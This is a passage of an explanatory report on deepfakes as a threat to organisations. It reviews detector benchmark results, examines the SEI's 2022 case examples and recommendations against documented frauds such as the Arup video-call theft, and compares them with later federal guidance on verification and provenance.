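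*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that users of social media and a free checking service had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The material comprised 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Open-source detectors that had AUC scores close to 1 on their original tests scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this material. The paper reports an average drop of 50 per cent for video, 48 for audio and 45 for images, although the scores in its table give a drop of about 41 per cent for video.

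Commercial products did better, with the best reaching an accuracy of 78 per cent on video, 89 on audio and 82 on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labellers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide whether a recording was fake when they could not trace it. The test was harder than everyday use in one respect, because people tend to submit clips they can't judge for themselves.

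Chandra and colleagues then fine-tuned the open-source detectors on 60 per cent of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector improved to 75 per cent accuracy, close to the best commercial product. The researchers suspected that the companies' advantage came mainly from their training data, which is consistent with Gallagher's remark in 2022 that "the devil is in the data".

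Papers on newer detectors report much better results on datasets the detectors were not trained on. *Unveiling Deepfakes* (2026), for example, claims the best performance yet across several such datasets. But these datasets can contain the same kind of fake as the training data. *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026) argues for a stricter test, using fakes from generators whose output was not in the training data.

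*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that kind on nine detectors published in 2025 and 2026. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The best scored an AUC of 94.3 (50 is chance) on Celeb-DF++, a newer set of face swaps and talking faces. The researchers then tested the detectors on five-second clips of people speaking, created entirely by seven recent video generators. The same detector fell to 49.8, and the highest score among the nine was 69.7.

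Some scores were well below chance. One detector had an AUC of 13.6 on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos. AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes, so an imbalanced test set can't explain the score. The same kind of reversal is a possible explanation for the SEI's lowest scores.

Judging detectors built for altered faces on fully generated scenes is a little unfair. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one of them on clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, it scored at least 93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which were in its training data, but only about 70 on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Training on a different open generator, Wan 2.2, barely changed the average over all the generators, and training on a third, LTX 2.3, lowered it. New training data can therefore restore much of a detector's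 accuracy, but its maintainers have no sure way of knowing beforehand which data will work.

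## What did the SEI tell organisations and government to do?

At the Security Congress, Scanlon listed eight ways a deepfake could harm an organisation: theft of money, fake contracts, corporate espionage, theft of intellectual property, fake employees, fraudulent announcements, fraudulent advertisements and damage to its reputation. The SEI's March 2022 blog post, as quoted by IT World Canada, named cheap fakes made "with increasing scale and realism" and the liar's dividend as national security concerns.

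These threats need different defences. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, separated "narrowcast" fakes, which a criminal sends privately to one person or a small group, from "broadcast" fakes meant for the public. An employee who gets a suspicious call can check with the supposed caller before acting, but a company that finds a false announcement online has to convince strangers that it is false, including some who have already acted on it.

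### The evidence behind the SEI's cases

The $243,000 fraud took place in March 2019. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The chief executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and "the melody of his voice", and paid.

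The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, is the source of the claim that software produced the voice. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, believed the criminals had used a commercial product, and found that a copy of his own voice made with such a product sounded real. That shows the method was possible, but a good mimic could also have made the call. Investigators had identified no suspects when the police inquiry ended. Bateman wrote that the criminals "apparently" used voice cloning, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Scanlon went further, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and called the case the first known use of deepfakes to commit a crime.

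The calls to European politicians are a weaker example. In early 2021, members of parliament from Britain, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia held video meetings with a man posing as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Volkov and several of the politicians blamed a deepfake. About a week later, two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus gave a different account in The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*. They said Lexus, whose real name is Alexei Stolyarov, already resembled Volkov and had used only make-up and obscure camera angles. They are not ideal witnesses, but they showed the reporter some of their emails to the victims and appeared on a video call, where the resemblance was visible. The SEI used the case in its 2022 talks, more than a year after this account was published.

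Scanlon also told the Security Congress that someone had "deepfaked" the mayor of Kyiv, Vitali Klitschko. In June 2022 a fake Klitschko spoke by video to the mayors of Berlin, Vienna, Madrid and other cities. Meyer (2022) reported in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* that the journalist Daniel Laufer had matched five published images of the calls exactly to frames from a genuine interview Klitschko gave in April. Laufer suggested that the impostors had cut the interview into snippets and reassembled them live. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science and media, agreed that this was not a proper deepfake. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022).

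One of the three cases was possibly a deepfake, and the other two probably were not. The SEI was still right to warn about the calls, because the victims believed them. But a deepfake detector would have found little to flag in a real face wearing make-up or in genuine footage of Klitschko.

### "Fake deepfakes?" and the liar's dividend

Scanlon and Gallagher list two other cases under the heading "Fake deepfakes?", and later reporting supports their doubts. In the first, Pennsylvania prosecutors accused a woman of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. They had backed away from the claim by May 2021 because police could not confirm that anyone had falsified the video, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment* (2021). The woman still faced trial for harassment. Gizmodo later reported that a teammate had sworn she saw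 someone film the video.

The other case came from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had dropped out of sight after a stroke. The government released a video of his New Year's address on 31 December 2018, and his stiff movements led critics to call it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Forensic analysis has not shown that the video was a deepfake, according to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, which attributes his appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. People had doubted his health before the video was released. The public had little information for months, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), and even after the vice president announced the stroke on 9 December, many wondered why Bongo had appeared only in a few pictures and a silent video.

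Neither case is a clear example of the liar's dividend, since the people who alleged a deepfake may have believed it. The term, which *DeepFake the menace* credits to Citron and Chesney, fits better when someone has a motive to deny what a camera recorded. Human Rights Watch noted that governments had tried to discredit genuine video of abuses in this way. Honest mistakes still make such denials easier, because they get the public used to hearing that real footage is fake. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, for example, internet users dismissed real footage while fakes circulated beside it, according to DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024).

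### The recommendations

Scanlon gave the Security Congress ten recommendations. The Deepfakes Day list had seven, including an invitation to contact the SEI. Each recommendation is one line on a slide, so any account of how it would work in practice is partly inference.

Both lists begin with understanding what forgers and detectors can do, learning the signs of a fake, and training staff. Training matters because an employee who doesn't know that software can copy a voice has no reason to doubt one. It also has to cover what to do when something seems fake, because an employee who is afraid to question the boss may not act on a suspicion.

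Scanlon then advised organisations to review their workflows for places where a deepfake could do harm, such as any step at which a familiar voice or face is enough to move money, reset a password or release a document. The next recommendation was a policy on what people may do on voice or video instructions, which would address those weaknesses. For instance, a company might decide that no call can authorise a payment to a new bank account, however senior the caller.

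Such a policy would require out-of-band verification, in which the employee confirms the request through a separate channel, such as a call to a number already in the company's directory. A number supplied in the request is unsafe because the forger may answer it. At Deepfakes Day, Scanlon and Gallagher instead recommended "multi-factor" verification, which requires more than one kind of proof of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone, but the caller could give both in the same conversation.

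Scanlon also told organisations to watermark their media "literally and figuratively", but the slide doesn't explain the figurative part. A literal watermark is a visible or hidden mark that lets others check where a file came from. It helps against a false public announcement only if the organisation marks everything it publishes and the audience knows to look for the mark. It doesn't protect an employee who receives a deepfake phone call. A related recommendation was to be ready to combat misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, presumably by deciding beforehand who will issue a denial and where.

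The most memorable advice was to ask a suspicious caller to "turn your head". Angus Chen, who attended the talk, explained why in an account that first appeared on Cybersecurity Insiders and survives as a repost. Deepfake tools still struggled with three-dimensional movement, and fixing the errors took a lot of work before and after the neural network ran, which a forger has no time to do on a live call. Scanlon predicted that this problem could be overcome within five years, by 2027, after which the test might no longer work. A face that breaks up as it turns is good evidence of a fake, but a smooth turn does little to prove that the caller is genuine. Stolyarov in his make-up would have passed easily. The false Klitschko would have had more trouble, because old interview footage wouldn't show him turning his head when asked.

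The two lists differ most on detection software. Scanlon and Gallagher told the Deepfakes Day audience to use it, while Scanlon told the Security Congress to use it "(eventually)". Both slide decks included the same disappointing results from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, so new data doesn't explain the change. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Scanlon said at the Congress that detectors "aren't practical right now". The Congress advice was better, given how badly detectors did on unfamiliar fakes.

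### A fraudulent payment request

The 2019 call to the British energy firm shows which of these measures matter. Training might have made the chief executive wary of a one-hour deadline, but he would still have recognised the voice. Over the phone, he could not have inspected the caller's face or asked him to turn his head. A rule against paying on a phone instruction would have prevented the payment if he had followed it, and would have given him a polite reason to hang up. He could then have rung his boss on the usual number, which would have exposed the fraud.

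The criminals rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and then a third time to ask for another payment. He refused because two ordinary details had made him suspicious. The reimbursement hadn't arrived, and the third call came from an Austrian number.

Checking a request through a second channel only works if the employee chooses the channel. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, joint guidance from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in September 2023, describes an attempted fraud from that May. An impostor using an executive's voice made a poor-quality WhatsApp call, then suggested a Teams meeting, where the screen appeared to show the executive in an office. When that connection also proved poor, the impostor switched to text messages and pressed for a wire transfer. The employee became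 suspicious and ended the conversation. Each switch could have looked like confirmation, even though the same criminal was using all three channels.

The engineering firm Arup lost about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to a similar trick in early 2024. According to Hong Kong police, an employee doubted an email about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, but was convinced after joining a video conference with deepfakes of the officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers and learned of the fraud only after contacting head office.

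Making that contact before the first transfer would probably have saved the money. A rule against authorising secret payments on a video call would also have helped, as would requiring approval from a second person who had not been on the call. The SEI's lists do not include a second approver, though this is a common safeguard. Asking the officer to turn his head might also have worked, since police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, but few employees would ask that of a senior executive in front of colleagues.

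Calling back also worked in Berlin. The mayor's office had seen no sign that the caller was fake, but the mayor, Franziska Giffey, grew suspicious when the false Klitschko asked for help sending Ukrainian men home to fight. During a break in the call, her office contacted Ukraine's ambassador, who checked with Kyiv, according to the Washington Examiner's *European mayors fooled by deepfake of Kyiv Mayor Vitali Klitschko*.

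Fake job applicants are harder to check, because the employer has no earlier relationship with them and no trusted number to ring. The impostors Scanlon described used the LinkedIn profiles of qualified people. An employer could contact the real person through a former workplace, or ask the applicant to show an identity document in person. The SEI's lists include nothing specific to hiring, although the threat has continued. In testimony to the US Senate, Ferraro (2026) still singled out the use of AI-generated identities to get remote jobs.

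### Visible cues

Scanlon and Gallagher taught 11 "practical cues". Some concern movement, such as flickering, a lack of blinking, awkward head positions and speech that looks lip-synced. Others are visible in a still picture: oversmoothed skin, odd hair or skin colours, double eyebrows, misplaced moles, the wrong glare on glasses, and a missing or mismatched earring. Many of these result from how face swaps work. For example, the software generates each frame separately, so small differences between frames appear as flicker.

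By October 2024, Scanlon's list had changed. Carnegie Mellon University published five signs that still included glasses, earrings, skin tone and flickering light, but not blinking. New signs included shadows that fall in more than one direction and reactions that don't match the words, such as a straight face during a shocking statement. Scanlon also told voters to look for jump cuts, because AI systems were "largely unable to create long deepfake videos from one point of view".

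Length soon became an unreliable sign. In June 2025, Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025) examined a video in which Ibrahim Traoré, the country's military ruler, appeared to speak at a podium for more than 25 minutes. Experts judged that the video was likely AI-generated, possibly from a single real image. A forger could have joined many shorter clips, but viewers who took length as a sign of authenticity would still have been misled. The fake Ecuadorian news anchor that WITNESS examined showed that lighting is no longer a safe guide either.

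The evidence on people's ability to spot fakes is also discouraging. Human examiners caught every deepfake in Mehta and colleagues' 2023 study, but novices had made them. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025), the computer scientist Siwei Lyu wrote that deepfaked faces, voices and full-body performances improved during 2025 far beyond what many experts had expected, and that voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, from October 2026, cites an estimate by the security company Doppel that fewer than 10 per cent of people can recognise an audio deepfake. Doppel has an interest in a low figure, but even a much higher one would mean that most people can't rely on their ears.

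Cues also raise false alarms. When Trump released a video about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, a glitch made many viewers think it was a deepfake. Several experts concluded that it wasn't, according to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns*, and ordinary editing can produce the same artificial look. Cues don't catch cruder deceptions either. The researcher Matthew Stamm pointed out in Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022) that many people believed a video of Nancy Pelosi that someone had just slowed down to make her seem drunk.

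A visible flaw is still a good reason to check a video, and Scanlon's 2024 advice to acknowledge a doubt and then try to verify remains sound. But it is dangerous to assume that a video without visible flaws must be real.

### The federal guidance of 2023

The NSA, FBI and CISA covered much of the same ground a year after the SEI's talks, with more emphasis on technology.

| Measure | Deepfakes Day, 2022 | Security Congress, 2022 | Federal guidance, 2023 |
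|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Yes | Yes | Yes, including how to report a suspected fake |
| Review of weak points | Not listed | Yes, in workflows | Yes, followed by rehearsals |
| Rules for voice and video instructions | Yes | Yes | No separate rule, but stresses verification for payments |
| Identity checks | Multi-factor | Out-of-band | Multi-factor, with tests that the caller is live |
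| "Turn your head" | Not listed | Yes | Automated liveness tests instead |
| Watermarks | Not listed | Yes | Yes, with standards for recording a file's origin |
| Detection software | Yes | "Eventually" | Yes |

The guidance improves on the SEI's lists by recommending tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. It recommends including executives because criminals are most likely to impersonate them. It also tells organisations to report deepfakes to the government so that others can learn of new methods.

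Its advice on verifying identity is less convincing. NSA, FBI and CISA include "known personal details" and biometrics among the acceptable proofs. But the same document describes impostors who used stolen personal information in job interviews, and deepfakes can copy a voice, which is a biometric. A one-time code is safer, and calling back on a known number is safer still, because it doesn't depend on anything the caller provides.

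The agencies suggest a detection method that the SEI's lists lack. An organisation can train a detector on hours of genuine recordings of one executive, so it learns that person's habits of speech and movement. The detector then looks for departures from those habits instead of traces of a particular tool, so it has less trouble with unfamiliar generators. The method takes a lot of work for each person, so it suits a minister or chief executive better than a whole finance department.

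The agencies also recommended standards for recording where a file came from and who edited it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI* (2025) reports that one of these, Content Credentials, has since spread, including to videos from OpenAI's Sora. But the federal guidance notes that social media platforms often strip the information attached to a file, so a missing record doesn't prove that a video is fake.

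The agencies saw a narrower threat than the SEI did. In 2023 they found little evidence that states were using sophisticated deepfakes against organisations, and said financial fraud was far more common. The payment rules and the call back, the cheapest items on the SEI's lists, are therefore the most useful for most organisations.

Later advice has been similar. A speaker quoted in ISC2's *Deepfake Technology Blurring Reality* (2024) suggested that families and colleagues agree on a pass phrase, and that a chief executive send messages only through fixed channels. The FBI recommended a secret word to families that December. A pass phrase works within a single call, so it is quicker than ringing back, but it fails once a criminal learns it. Fixed channels have a similar weakness because criminals can imitate them. The invitations from the false Klitschko came from an email address that looked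 like it belonged to the Kyiv mayor's office.
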